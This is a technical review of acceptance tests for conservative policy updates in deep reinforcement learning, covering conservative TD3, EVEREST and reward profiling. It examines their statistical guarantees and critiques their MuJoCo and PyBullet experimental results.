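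As the agent's confidence grows, it passes control to the benchmark less often. An agent that is too pessimistic may never take over, and so do no better than the benchmark. Khanna and colleagues also acknowledge that a probabilistic rule can't prevent every violation.

EVEREST's acceptance test measures whole episodes and doesn't depend on the critic. Its admissible set, however, requires judging each action in each state. In a task like Hopper, no agent can run fresh episodes from every state to check, so those judgements have to come from learned estimates, and the external guarantee again depends on the accuracy of these estimates.

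### Reward profiling

*Stabilizing Policy Gradient Methods via Reward Profiling* (Ahmed, Bergou and colleagues, 2025) introduces a wrapper that compares returns and works with any policy-gradient method, including PPO, TRPO, DDPG and TD3. The base method proposes new weights $\theta_{\text{new}}$ to replace the current $\theta_{\text{old}}$. The wrapper runs each candidate for $E$ episodes, computes its mean return $\hat J$, and then applies one of three rules.

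*Lookback* keeps the new weights if they did at least as well, and otherwise restores the old ones:

$$\theta \leftarrow \begin{cases}\theta_{\text{new}} & \text{if } \hat J(\theta_{\text{new}}) \ge \hat J(\theta_{\text{old}}),\\ \theta_{\text{old}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

*Mix-up* compares the old weights with a blend of old and new:

$$\theta_{\text{mix}} = \lambda\,\theta_{\text{new}} + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{old}}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \arg\max_{\{\theta_{\text{old}},\,\theta_{\text{mix}}\}} \hat J .$$

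*Three-Points* runs all three candidates and keeps the best:

$$\theta \leftarrow \arg\max_{\{\theta_{\text{old}},\,\theta_{\text{new}},\,\theta_{\text{mix}}\}} \hat J .$$

Ahmed and colleagues introduced Mix-up's blend of weights because Lookback can get stuck when noise hides real improvements. If the base method takes a single gradient step, Mix-up is Lookback with a step $\lambda$ times as long. They compare it to a trust region that needs little computation, since a small $\lambda$ keeps the weights close to the old ones. But Kakade and Langford proved their bound for a random mixture of actions, not a blend of weights, so any protection against a bad blend comes from running the blended policy.

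The wrapper doesn't use a significance test, and the experiments use only five episodes per candidate. Suppose again that returns have a standard deviation of 900. An update that lowers the true return by 300 passes Lookback about 30% of the time, while a Welch test at δ = 0.1 on the same episodes would accept it about 4% of the time. Lookback also accepts a true gain of 300 more often, about 70% of the time compared with 22% for the Welch test. Three-Points is the least conservative of the rules. If all three candidates are equally good, it moves away from the old policy two times out of three.

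A strict test would also lose more progress here than in the method of Tessler and colleagues, where a rejected online policy keeps its weights and continues to improve. Lookback discards rejected updates, so it loses the progress from any good update it wrongly rejects. This is a reason to prefer a lenient rule in a wrapper that rolls back, even though such a rule accepts more harmful updates.

In most of the experiments, each round lasts 10,000 simulator steps, so a run of 100,000 steps contains only about ten decisions. The agent also trains on the episodes from the comparisons, so the wrapper needs no extra simulator steps. For a simulation with 20 robot arms, Ahmed and colleagues replaced the comparison of means with a vote. Every 50 episodes, five of the arms compare the old, new and blended policies, and the majority choice becomes the shared policy.

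*Learning When to Refine* (2026) applies a rule like Lookback outside robotics, to a policy that decides how a neural-network solver for differential equations spends a limited refinement budget. After each round of training, the old and new policies run on the same validation trajectories, and the new one replaces the old one only if it strictly lowers the average error. This check guards against a policy that fits its training targets well but leads the solver into states where it does badly.

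Using the same trajectories for both policies removes much of the noise, because an unusually hard case counts against both. With fresh, independent episodes, two Hopper policies start from different random poses, and part of the difference between their means comes from the poses. However, a policy can win on a fixed validation set by suiting those particular cases, and the risk grows with every round that reuses them. *Learning When to Refine* has at most five rounds per run and keeps a separate test set for the final evaluation.

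## What the confidence level does and does not guarantee

Tessler and colleagues call their method stable because, "with high probability, the performance of the policy improves". They reason that if every new target policy has passed a test at, say, 90% confidence, then each replacement has a 90% probability of being an improvement, and a long series of replacements will approach the best policy and stay near it. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) similarly argues that a driving agent should improve monotonically if it adopts only policies that pass a confidence test.

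The second step doesn't follow from the first. The other two need assumptions that training often violates.

### The random-walk model

The first version of the paper supports the third step with a simple model, in which performance is a position on a ladder with $n$ levels. Each test moves the policy up one level with probability $1-\delta$ and down one level with probability $\delta$. An upward step at the top or a downward step at the bottom leaves the policy where it is.

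Let $p_i$ be the share of time that the walk spends on level $i$ in the long run. It has to cross from level $i$ to level $i+1$ as often as it crosses back, so

$$p_i\,(1-\delta) = p_{i+1}\,\delta, \qquad \frac{p_{i+1}}{p_i} = \frac{1-\delta}{\delta}.$$

At $\delta = 0.1$, each level is nine times as likely as the one below it. On a long ladder these shares form a geometric series, and the top level gets

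$$p_n \approx 1 - \frac{\delta}{1-\delta} = \frac{1-2\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which is 89% at $\delta = 0.1$ and 75% at $\delta = 0.2$. At $\delta = 0.5$ all levels are equally likely.

The printed proposition mistakenly gives an upward step the probability $\delta$, which would put the policy on the bottom level 89% of the time. The accompanying text and the proof's main equation use $1-\delta$, which is clearly what Tessler and colleagues meant, but the proof's equations for the top and bottom levels match neither version.

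Even the corrected walk doesn't improve monotonically. A policy at the top has a 10% chance of moving down at each test, so the chance of ten tests in a row without a downward step is 35%.

Tessler and colleagues offer the walk as intuition and acknowledge that it is "not an exact representation" of training. In training, steps vary in size, so a single bad replacement could undo many good ones. Most tests also leave the policy unchanged, so the outcome depends on the ratio of upward to downward moves, which changes during training.

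Suppose that early on, 20% of candidates are one level better and the test accepts half of them, while the other 80% are one level worse and the test accepts 2% of them. The policy moves up in 10% of tests and down in 1.6%, so each level is about six times as likely as the one below. Close to the best policy, perhaps only 1% of candidates are better. The policy then moves up in 0.5% of tests and down in about 2%, so each level is less likely than the one below. The policy would settle around the level where the two rates balance, which may be well below the best one.

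### How many accepted policies are better

The error level limits how often the test accepts a candidate that is no better. The share of accepted candidates that are better also depends on how often training produces better candidates and how often the test detects them. Tessler and colleagues blur this distinction when they describe the p-value as "the confidence in the null hypothesis". A p-value is calculated assuming the null hypothesis is true, so it can't be the probability of that hypothesis.

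Suppose that 20 of 100 candidates are better than the target policy and the other 80 are exactly as good. With ten episodes per policy and $\delta = 0.1$, the test might detect half of the better ones. It would then accept 10 better candidates and 8 equal ones, so 44% of the replacements would be no improvement, even though the test works as intended. The table shows how this share changes for the same candidates with a smaller $\delta$ or more episodes.

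| Test | Better candidates accepted | Equal candidates accepted | Share of acceptances that are no improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 episodes, δ = 0.1 | 10 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 44% |
| 10 episodes, δ = 0.05 | 7 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 36% |
| 40 episodes, δ = 0.1 | 18 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 31% |
| 40 episodes, δ = 0.01 | 12 of 20 | 0.8 of 80 | 6% |

Replacing a policy with an equally good one does no harm, however, and the worse a candidate is, the less often it passes. If returns are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 900, the ten-episode test at $\delta = 0.1$ accepts a policy that is 180 points worse in 4% to 5% of tests, and one that is 1,000 points worse in about one test in 10,000. The expected loss per test is at most about 8 points, no matter how much worse the candidate is.

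Fewer than 90% of replacements are improvements, but the protection against a collapse is much stronger than 90% would suggest. That protection matters more for this method, and it depends heavily on the assumption that returns are normally distributed.

### Errors over a whole run

The error level applies to each test separately. If a run tests a new policy every 10,000 training steps and all episodes run to full length, a budget of a million interactions allows about 33 tests. If every candidate is exactly as good as the target, the chance of at least one false acceptance is $1 - 0.9^{33}$, or 97%. Testing every 50,000 steps allows about 14 tests and lowers the chance to 77%.

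Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, presented an algorithm that repeatedly tests new policies against a required level of performance. They wrote that the chance of accepting at least one bad policy in $k$ rounds is at most $2\delta$. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this bound to $k\delta$, the sum of the error probabilities of the rounds. At $\delta = 0.05$, the printed bound is 10% for any number of rounds, but the correct bound grows with each round and reaches 100% after 20.

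Thomas left open whether the slightly better bound $1-(1-\delta)^k$ also holds for that algorithm, because its rounds share training data. The bound does hold for an acceptance test that runs fresh episodes each time, provided each test has its stated error level. Accepting a better candidate is no error, and whatever happened earlier in the run, the test accepts a candidate that isn't better with probability at most $\delta$.

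A guarantee for the whole run, such as internal stability as Khanna and colleagues define it, needs a much stricter test. Keeping the total error over 33 tests at 10% limits each test to an error level of about 0.3%. With a standard deviation of 900 and ten episodes per policy, this raises the required gain from 540 points to about 1,250, more than a third of a good Hopper policy's return.

If the number of tests isn't known in advance, the algorithm can make each test stricter than the last. An error level of $6\delta/(\pi^2 k^2)$ for the $k$-th test works, because these levels never add up to more than $\delta$, however long the run lasts. But late improvements become very hard to accept, since the 33rd test would have an error level of about 0.00006.

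### Ten episodes and non-normal returns

The t-test assumes that returns, or at least averages of ten returns, are normally distributed. Computing the p-value from the normal distribution instead of the t-distribution raises the real error level from 10% to 11% or 12%. The shape of the return distribution can affect the error level far more.

Suppose the target policy makes the Hopper score close to 3,400 in every episode. The online policy hops faster and scores close to 3,500 in 95% of episodes, but it falls early in the other 5% and scores 500. Its true average is 3,350, which is worse than the target policy's. In 60% of ten-episode evaluations, the online policy never falls. It then looks 100 points better with almost no variation, so the test almost certainly accepts it. The test's real error rate in this case is 60%, six times the stated level.

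Thomas and colleagues measured how skewed data affects a 95% lower bound for an average. They drew samples from a gamma distribution, which has a long upper tail, and repeated this 100,000 times for each sample size. The t-test bound was wrong less than 5% of the time for small samples, and its error rate approached 5% as the samples grew. The long upper tail was harmless here, but the returns of a robot that usually succeeds and occasionally falls have a long *lower* tail, which makes a small sample look too good.

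When both policies' returns have the same skew, its effects largely cancel in the difference. The danger is greatest when a reliable policy is compared with a faster but less reliable one, as in the example.

For returns with an unknown distribution, Tessler and colleagues suggest bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed returns, or the Mann–Whitney test, which compares ranks. Neither solves this problem. Resampling ten episodes without a fall never produces a fall. The Mann–Whitney test measures which policy tends to win when single episodes are compared, and here the worse policy wins 95% of the comparisons.

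### Why accepted policies look better than they are

Rerunning the target policy at every test removes the bias in its stored score, but the gains measured at acceptance are still inflated.

If candidates are exactly as good as the target policy, again with a standard deviation of 900 and ten episodes, 10% of them still pass the test at $\delta = 0.1$ by chance. Their measured gain averages about 700 points, roughly half from lucky episodes of the candidate and half from unlucky episodes of the target policy. The gains logged at each replacement can therefore be large even if the policy never improves. An unbiased estimate of the gain requires new episodes, run after the decision to replace the target policy.

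The driving agent described above compares a lower confidence bound for the candidate policy with a plain estimate for the current policy, so it doesn't allow for error in that estimate. If the estimate is too low, the candidate can pass without being better.

Reusing test data creates a subtler bias. Thomas and colleagues use a fifth of their data to choose a candidate policy and test it once on the rest. If an algorithm tried two candidates on all the data and returned whichever passed, its error rate could reach $2\delta$. One version of their repeated algorithm discards the test data after each successful replacement. Another keeps the data, even though they influenced which policies the agent ran next and therefore which candidates it later proposed. Its guarantee strictly holds only until the first change of policy. Thomas and colleagues still recommend this version because larger test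 sets make it much more useful, and they expect the bias to be small.

### What an average return leaves out

Even a perfect test with unlimited episodes would compare only average scores. Suppose the old policy always scores 3,400, while a new one scores 3,600 in 98% of episodes and falls immediately in the other 2%, for an average of about 3,530. The test should accept the new policy because its average is higher, but someone with a physical robot might strongly prefer the old one.

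Ten episodes are also too few to rule out rare failures. A policy that fails in 26% of episodes has a 5% chance of completing ten without a failure. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 episodes without a failure. A test meant to prevent failures should therefore count them separately or compare the averages of the worst episodes.

### How many episodes a proof requires

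Ahmed and colleagues give a guarantee for reward profiling that doesn't assume normal returns. It rests on Hoeffding's inequality, which needs only independent episodes and known limits on the return. If discounted returns lie between 0 and $B$, the average $\hat J$ of $E$ episodes satisfies

$$\Pr\big(|\hat J - J| \ge \epsilon\big) \le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{2E\epsilon^2}{B^2}\right).$$

Ahmed and colleagues allow each estimate an error probability of $\delta/T$, where $T$ is the number of checks in the run. Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta/T$ and solving for $E$ gives

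$$E = \frac{B^2}{2\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2T}{\delta}.$$

At each check, the new policy's estimated return may be up to $\epsilon$ too high and the old policy's up to $\epsilon$ too low. So, with probability $1-\delta$, no accepted update in the whole run lowers the true return by more than $2\epsilon$.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, $B$ is 100. For a tolerance of $\epsilon = 5$, 1,000 checks and $\delta = 0.1$, the formula requires about 1,980 episodes per policy at every check. It still permits a loss of 10 per switch. At 1,000 steps per episode, a full run would need about four billion simulator steps for the checks alone.

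The formula for the required number of episodes is correct, but its proof miscounts slightly. Each check involves two estimates, so there are $2T$ in total, and an error probability of $\delta/T$ for each adds up to $2\delta$. Correcting this with two-sided bounds would replace $\ln(2T/\delta)$ with $\ln(4T/\delta)$ and raise the requirement to about 2,120 episodes. However, one-sided bounds are enough, because underestimating the new policy or overestimating the old one can't cause a harmful acceptance. They halve the error probability of each estimate, which brings the total back to $\delta$ with the original formula.

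Ahmed and colleagues explain that the formula covers the worst case, that returns varied much less in practice, and that five to ten episodes were enough. That may be so, but the theorem does not support using so few. With ten episodes and the other numbers unchanged, the permitted loss is about 141, more than the full range of returns. Even 200 episodes, the most they tried, is only a tenth of what the formula requires.

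They also describe the number of episodes needed as growing only with $\log T$ over $T$ iterations. That rate applies to each check at a fixed tolerance $\epsilon$. Their convergence theorem lets $\epsilon$ shrink in proportion to $T^{-1/4}$, so the number of episodes per check grows roughly with $\sqrt{T}$.

### Can small losses add up?

A permitted loss of 10 per switch becomes serious over many switches. The return could fall from 80 to 71, then to 62 and 53, without violating the guarantee. The proof of the convergence theorem doesn't account for this. It assumes the final policy can't be more than $2\epsilon$ worse than the best one seen, because the algorithm reverts every harmful update. But the algorithm can't revert a loss it failed to detect, and the next check compares the new candidate with the already worse policy.

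Such a decline is very unlikely with the full number of episodes. If returns have a standard deviation of 25, the standard error of the difference is about 0.8 with 1,980 episodes per policy, and a loss of 9 would practically never pass. With five episodes per policy, the standard error is about 16, and the same loss passes 28% of the time. Losses then add up unless the base algorithm proposes enough real improvements to make up for them.

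The simplest repair is to accept a new policy only when its measured average is higher by a margin of at least $2\epsilon$. The same proof then rules out any loss, with probability $1-\delta$ for the run, but the algorithm also rejects small improvements. Tessler and colleagues tried requiring a minimum improvement and found that the right margin differed between tasks, and that runs often settled early on a poor policy.

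Another remedy is to keep an old policy as a fixed reference and test every candidate against both the reference and the candidate's predecessor. Losses relative to the reference then can't accumulate, though the agent may still lose any improvement it has made over the reference.

### Tighter bounds and sequential tests

Hoeffding's inequality is costly partly because it allows for returns that jump between the two extremes. An *empirical Bernstein bound* uses the observed variance instead, and Tessler and colleagues suggest it for tasks where the range of returns is known. The version that Thomas and colleagues adapt for their algorithm gives, for $m$ episodes with sample variance $s^2$,

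$$J \ge \hat J - \sqrt{\frac{2s^2\ln(2/\delta)}{m}} - \frac{7B\ln(2/\delta)}{3(m-1)} .$$

The first correction is small if returns vary little. The second contains the full range $B$ and shrinks as $m$ grows. It protects against rare bad episodes missing from the sample, such as the falls of the fast Hopper policy.

The table compares what different methods need to guarantee, as before, a loss of at most 10 per switch over 1,000 checks, with a total error of 10%. The last two rows assume a standard deviation of 10.

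| Method | Episodes per policy per check |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality for each policy | 1,980 |
| Hoeffding's inequality for the difference between the averages | 920 |
| Empirical Bernstein bound for each policy | 750 |
| Normally distributed averages with a known standard deviation | 28 |

Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the difference halves the number of episodes needed without adding an assumption, because both estimates are unlikely to be wrong by the maximum amount at once. The empirical Bernstein bound reduces the number somewhat further, but it would require about 500 episodes even if the returns didn't vary at all. Assuming normality gives the largest reduction, so most of the apparent confidence in a ten-episode acceptance test comes from that assumption.

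*Sequential tests* also save episodes, by stopping as soon as the evidence is clear. An ordinary t-test doesn't allow this. If the first ten episodes per policy aren't significant at $\delta = 0.1$, and the experimenter adds ten more and tests all twenty, the error probability rises to about 15%. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for robot policies that accounts for repeated looks at the data. The evaluator sets a maximum number of trials, and the test may stop early or end without a decision. It needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests, but it handles only success-or-failure outcomes, not returns.

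*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to any bounded score and to many policies. Each pair of policies starts with a share of the total error probability, and when the test decides one pair, its share passes to the undecided pairs. The probability of any wrong ranking stays below the chosen level. On robots, the method needed up to 50% fewer trials than other rigorous methods.

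This sharing of the error probability can't be used directly during training, because the method requires all comparisons to be fixed before data collection, and a learning agent keeps producing new policies. A sequential test for each candidate would work if later tests used stricter significance levels. It would reject a collapsed policy after a few episodes, and only close cases would need long tests.

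### Guarantees from old data

All these tests require running the new policy. For applications where running a bad policy is too costly or dangerous, *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) computes a lower bound on a policy's return from episodes that other policies generated.

The method is *importance sampling*. It multiplies the return of each recorded episode by the weight

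$$w = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

so that episodes which the new policy would produce more often count for more. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's return. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* adds a search for a promising candidate and returns it only if the lower bound exceeds a level that the user has chosen. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution.

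On Mountain Car, a small task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, the version with a strict bound found an improvement using 900 recorded episodes. A version that uses bootstrapping needed as few as 50, but it has no strict guarantee. Fewer than 0.6% of the tests of accepted policies were wrong, well below the permitted 5%. On Thomas and colleagues' gridworld, conservative policy iteration made no changes within the number of episodes they plotted.

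Long episodes are a serious problem for importance sampling. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability and the new one with probabilities of 60% and 40%. The variance of the importance weight is about 50 for episodes of 100 steps and about $10^{17}$ for 1,000 steps. Importance sampling fails with the deterministic actors of DDPG and TD3, because a recorded action with exploration noise almost never matches the actor's choice exactly, so the weight is almost always zero.

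Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, avoid importance sampling. They count how often each action occurs in each state of the data. Where the count is below a threshold, the new policy has to copy the old one, called the baseline, and elsewhere it may improve on it. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) states the usual guarantee as

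$$\Pr\big(v^{\pi_{\text{new}}}(s_0) \ge v^{\pi_{\text{old}}}(s_0) - \zeta\big) > 1-\delta,$$

where $\zeta$ is the permitted loss.

The theory requires finitely many states and a very large amount of data. For a grid with 25 states and four actions, the formula that Laroche and colleagues start from requires about 8 million observations of every action in every state, given a discount factor of 0.95, $\delta = 0.1$ and a permitted loss of 10% of the largest possible value. In practice they treat this threshold as a setting to tune. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls the required amount of data substantial.

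Policies that make a single yes-or-no choice for each case are easier to certify because there is no long product of weights. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) computes a lower bound on the improvement of such a policy over a baseline, using data that played no part in choosing the policy. In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions, the error rate stayed at or below the intended 5%.

Researchers tend to lower the confidence level when strict settings prove too cautious. In experiments by Laroche and colleagues, high-confidence policy improvement performed best at $\delta = 0.9$, a confidence level of only 10%. Tessler and colleagues lowered theirs to 20% for Ant. A test at such a level accepts some policies that look *worse* than the old one. It may still reject disastrous policies, but passing it is no longer evidence of improvement.

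*Conservative exploration* offers a guarantee about performance during learning. Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, require that after every episode $k$,

$$\sum_{l=1}^{k} J(\pi_l) \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,k\,J(\pi_{\text{base}}),$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$ for the whole run. The agent estimates the left-hand side cautiously from old episodes and runs the baseline whenever a new policy might violate the condition.

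The guarantee protects the total return but allows single episodes to fail. If the baseline's return is 2,500 per episode and $\alpha = 0.1$, each episode with the baseline adds 250 points to the margin above the required minimum. After nine of them, the agent can have an episode with a return of zero and still meet the requirement.

The proof assumes, among other things, that all the policies the agent may choose produce sufficiently similar episodes. In their version for deep networks, Daoudi and colleagues replace importance sampling with learned value estimates, so the proof no longer applies. In three runs each on Hopper and HalfCheetah, the agent met the condition most of the time. The researchers had to tighten the condition to compensate for overestimated values, so the critic's errors are a problem here too.

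Fresh trials avoid all these estimation difficulties, and Tessler and colleagues argue that they also need less data. However, they require running untested policies in the environment. With 33 tests of ten episodes each, a run includes 330 test episodes with candidate policies whose performance may have collapsed. In simulation, these episodes only take computing time, but a physical robot could fall during any of them. Skipping the tests wouldn't remove this risk, because the untested online policy also gathers the training data.

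## What the MuJoCo experiments show

A ten-episode test has no strict guarantee but may prevent most collapses in practice. Tessler and colleagues tried their method on the six MuJoCo tasks described at the start, with TD3 as the base algorithm. The two versions of their paper use different settings and different measures of stability.

### TD3's least stable runs

The first version compares conservative TD3 with ordinary TD3, using five runs of each per task. Conservative TD3 tests its online policy every 1,000 training steps, running ten episodes per policy and requiring 90% confidence. For the learning curves, Tessler and colleagues evaluated every agent separately, over 100 episodes per point.

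For each task, the table gives the largest standard deviation of performance that any run had over "the last 100 training episodes", so it describes the least stable run.

| Task | TD3 | Conservative TD3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 799 | 36 |
| Walker2d | 468 | 99 |
| HalfCheetah | 350 | 81 |
| Ant | 902 | 57 |
| InvertedPendulum | 139 | 0 |
| InvertedDoublePendulum | 2,409 | 6 |

The pendulum tasks show the problem most clearly, because TD3 reaches the maximum return there and then loses it. If a run scored 1,000 on InvertedPendulum at 98 of 100 points and close to 0 at the other two, its standard deviation would be 140, about the same as TD3's. On InvertedDoublePendulum, the standard deviation would be about 2,400 if seven of 100 scores were near zero and the rest were at the maximum.

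Tessler and colleagues report that returns on Ant vary a great deal from one episode to the next, which is hard to reconcile with a standard deviation of 57 for single episodes. They probably use "episodes" to mean points on the learning curve, each an average over 100 episodes. An unchanged policy would produce a standard deviation of 57 across such averages if its single-episode returns had a standard deviation of 570.

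Part of the gap may come from which network was evaluated. Papers usually report the online policy's performance, but when Tessler and colleagues plotted the online and target policies separately, the target policy was much steadier on every task. If the TD3 column follows the usual practice, the table compares TD3's online policy with a target policy.

They also discarded runs in which the agent never learned, such as Hopper runs that stayed at a return of about 40. They saw these failures with both algorithms and describe them as rare. Discarding these runs hardly affects the table, since a run stuck at 40 barely varies, but it makes both algorithms look more dependable than they are.

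### Stuck runs on Walker2d and Ant

On Walker2d, some conservative runs came close to the best possible performance and others settled on a worse policy. Tessler and colleagues explain that a run can get stuck searching for an improvement large enough to pass the test. Each run was still much steadier than the TD3 runs, so on this task the method made training stable but not reproducible.

The method failed more clearly on Ant, where results were poor both in individual runs and on average. The settings came from experiments on Hopper, and on Ant the difference between the two policies' mean returns was small compared with the variation between episodes. The test therefore seldom reached 90% confidence, even when the online policy was probably better.

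Lowering the required confidence to 20% eased the problem but made the test more permissive. With ten episodes per policy and a standard deviation of 900, the online policy passes even if its measured mean is up to 340 points lower than the target policy's. An equally good policy passes 80% of the time, and one that is truly 340 points worse passes half the time. The test still catches a real collapse, since a policy that is truly 1,500 points worse passes only about once in 500 tests. The improved Ant result is therefore evidence for a loose filter against collapses, but not much evidence for high-confidence improvement.

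On Hopper, Tessler and colleagues tried all 24 combinations of four confidence levels, three numbers of episodes per test and two test intervals. Agents learned faster with more frequent tests, and low confidence levels made training noisier. At high confidence levels, runs often failed to find a good policy when each test used few episodes, but succeeded with more episodes.

### The revised comparison

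In the second version, every run has a budget of a million simulator steps, including those used for tests, and tests are less frequent. The reliability measures of Chan and colleagues replace the table of standard deviations. This version also adds the two simpler rules that keep the policy with the higher mean return, one with re-evaluation and one without.

Ordinary TD3 performed best at first, but all three alternatives overtook it. Conservative TD3 had the best average performance by the end and the lowest dispersion throughout training.

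The results for the worst drops between evaluations were less clear. Conservative TD3 did better than ordinary TD3, but the rule without re-evaluation did about as well as conservative TD3 with half the test episodes. Tessler and colleagues call this "somewhat surprising". The rule without re-evaluation probably did well because it rarely replaces a policy late in the run.

No method had the smallest drops on every task. On InvertedPendulum, both simpler rules were less stable than the Welch test. The aggregate results are only rankings, based on five runs per task.

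Khanna and colleagues later compared the same four methods under the name EVEREST. On the average of the worst quarter of performance changes, all three alternatives did significantly better than TD3. Even the first version of the original paper mentions that replacing policies based on the mean alone "worked relatively well in practice". These results are fairly good evidence for freezing the target policy until a better one appears, but much weaker evidence that the decision needs a significance test.

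### Does stability mean better learning?

Tessler and colleagues report that their method improves overall performance as well as stability. The low standard deviations can't support the claim about performance, because a frozen policy's average return varies little by construction. Suppose a Hopper agent stops accepting new policies halfway through training, at a return of 1,000, and its returns on single episodes have a standard deviation of 360. Its averages over 100 episodes would have a standard deviation of 36, the figure in the table, although its policy is far from good.

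The higher average performance in the revised version is better evidence, but TD3's average includes its collapses. If a TD3 run finds a policy that scores 3,500 but drops to 1,000 at every fifth evaluation, its average is 3,000. A conservative run that stays at 3,200 has a higher average, even though TD3 found the better policy and a user could have saved it.

A fair baseline would therefore be ordinary TD3 that keeps its best checkpoint. It would train as usual, with Polyak averaging, and run the same tests on the same budget to decide which policy to save, but the saved policy would not affect training. If conservative TD3 still did better, the advantage would have to come from how freezing the target policy affects learning, for example by giving the critic a fixed policy to evaluate. Neither version of the paper includes this comparison. The two simpler rules don't provide it either,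 because they also freeze the policy that the critic evaluates.

TD7 shows that saving checkpoints can add little overhead. Fujimoto and colleagues judge each policy by its *worst* assessment episode instead of its mean, to penalise unstable policies. This also lets them stop an assessment as soon as one episode scores below the saved policy's result. The fast Hopper policy from earlier, which falls in 5% of episodes, would fall at least once in 20 episodes 64% of the time, and a single fall would be enough to reject it. Fujimoto and colleagues found that 20 or more assessment episodes didn't harm the final policy but slowed early learning, because an outdated policy kept gathering the data. TD7 therefore starts with short assessments.

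In the first version, the distance penalty and the noise in the weights could also affect learning, so the difference from TD3 doesn't isolate the effect of the acceptance test.

The experiments also provide little evidence about reproducibility, which they weren't meant to test, because they cover only five seeds per configuration and leave out failed runs. Agarwal and colleagues found that five or fewer runs have been common since the deep Q-network was introduced.

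### What the tests cost

A test with ten episodes per policy can take 20,000 simulator steps, and always does on HalfCheetah. Testing every 1,000 steps, as in the first version, therefore adds about 20 million steps to a million steps of training.

The pseudocode in the first version counts steps only during training. If the experiments followed it, conservative TD3 used about 20 times as much simulation as ordinary TD3 on HalfCheetah. The TD7 paper's results for ordinary TD3, averaged over ten runs, suggest that extra simulation would have helped TD3 too.

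| Task | TD3 after 300,000 steps | After 1 million | After 5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,289 | 3,226 | 3,682 |
| Walker2d | 1,101 | 3,946 | 5,078 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,715 | 10,574 | 14,337 |
| Ant | 1,704 | 3,942 | 5,589 |

TD3's return rose by 14% on Hopper and 42% on Ant with five times as many steps. A comparison that leaves only one algorithm's extra simulation steps uncounted can therefore be misleading, even if that algorithm uses them only for testing.

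The revised version corrects this by counting the test episodes, which leaves the conservative agents fewer training steps. This probably explains part of TD3's early lead. It also makes the later result more impressive, because the conservative agents ended up ahead with less training.

The method could make up for some of the steps it spends on testing by learning from the test episodes, which the pseudocode doesn't add to the replay buffer. The amount of testing is harder to justify in the Hopper experiments with 100 episodes per policy, where some runs spent up to 200,000 steps on a test after every 1,000 steps of training.

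### EVEREST with a benchmark policy

Khanna and colleagues also tested the part of EVEREST that lets a benchmark policy take control where the learner isn't yet good enough. They used partly trained SAC agents as benchmarks for MuJoCo and partly trained deep Q-network agents for Atari. On every task, EVEREST did at least as well as the same learner without a benchmark. It did 40% better on Ant and 70% better on Enduro, an Atari racing game.

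EVEREST also fell less far below the benchmark's performance during training than the ordinary learner did. The agent gradually took over control from the benchmark and outperformed it.

The gains of 40% and 70% are hard to interpret because EVEREST, unlike the ordinary learner, starts with an already trained benchmark policy, whose good actions also provide better data. A fairer comparison would put the benchmark's experience in the ordinary learner's replay buffer, or start the learner from the benchmark's weights. The published summary also omits the number of seeds and whether test episodes count towards the training budget, so readers can't judge how reliable the gains are or how many episodes they required.

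### Reward profiling on eight tasks

Ahmed and colleagues tested their wrapper on three tasks from Box2D, a two-dimensional physics engine, and on five robots in the PyBullet simulator that are similar to MuJoCo's. They report convergence up to 1.5 times faster and return variance up to 1.75 times lower on some setups. The baselines were DDPG, PPO and TRPO with mostly default settings, each run with five seeds for 100,000 steps per seed.

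The table gives each algorithm's average final returns with and without Three-Points, the rule that chooses among the old, new and blended policies.

| Task | DDPG | with wrapper | PPO | with wrapper | TRPO | with wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BipedalWalker | −116 | −59 | −52 | 9 | 105 | −28 |
| CarRacing | −85 | −18 | −63 | 31 | −73 | 42 |
| LunarLander | −117 | 37 | −7 | −41 | −15 | 94 |
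| Ant | 141 | 378 | 823 | 864 | 898 | 838 |
| HalfCheetah | 576 | 931 | 97 | 96 | 228 | 392 |
| Hopper | 1,190 | 1,492 | 826 | 634 | 1,196 | 724 |
| Walker2D | 114 | 268 | 186 | 126 | 260 | 231 |
| Humanoid | −120 | 57 | 58 | 48 | 69 | 47 |

DDPG improved on all eight tasks, but PPO and TRPO improved on only three each. Mix-up, which chooses between the old policy and the blend, showed a similar pattern. It also lowered PPO's return on HalfCheetah from 97 to −1,004, one of the worst failures.

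With five seeds, many of the differences are uncertain. Ahmed and colleagues write that DDPG with Mix-up "dominates" on HalfCheetah, where it averaged 1,138 (standard deviation 186) and DDPG alone averaged 576 (standard deviation 750). A two-sided Welch test on these figures gives a p-value of about 0.17. The harm to TRPO on BipedalWalker is clearer, with a p-value of about 0.005 for Three-Points.

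The results on that task also show that low variance can be misleading. Mix-up reduced TRPO's variability there by 82%, the largest reduction in the paper, but the average return fell from 105 to −18. On Walker2D, variability increased for every combination of algorithm and rule.

With DDPG on CarRacing, all three rules ended with exactly the same average, −17.6, and the same standard deviation. This would happen if the wrapper rejected every update, leaving each run with its initial network. In that case, the large improvement over DDPG's −85 without the wrapper would only mean that training had made the policy worse.

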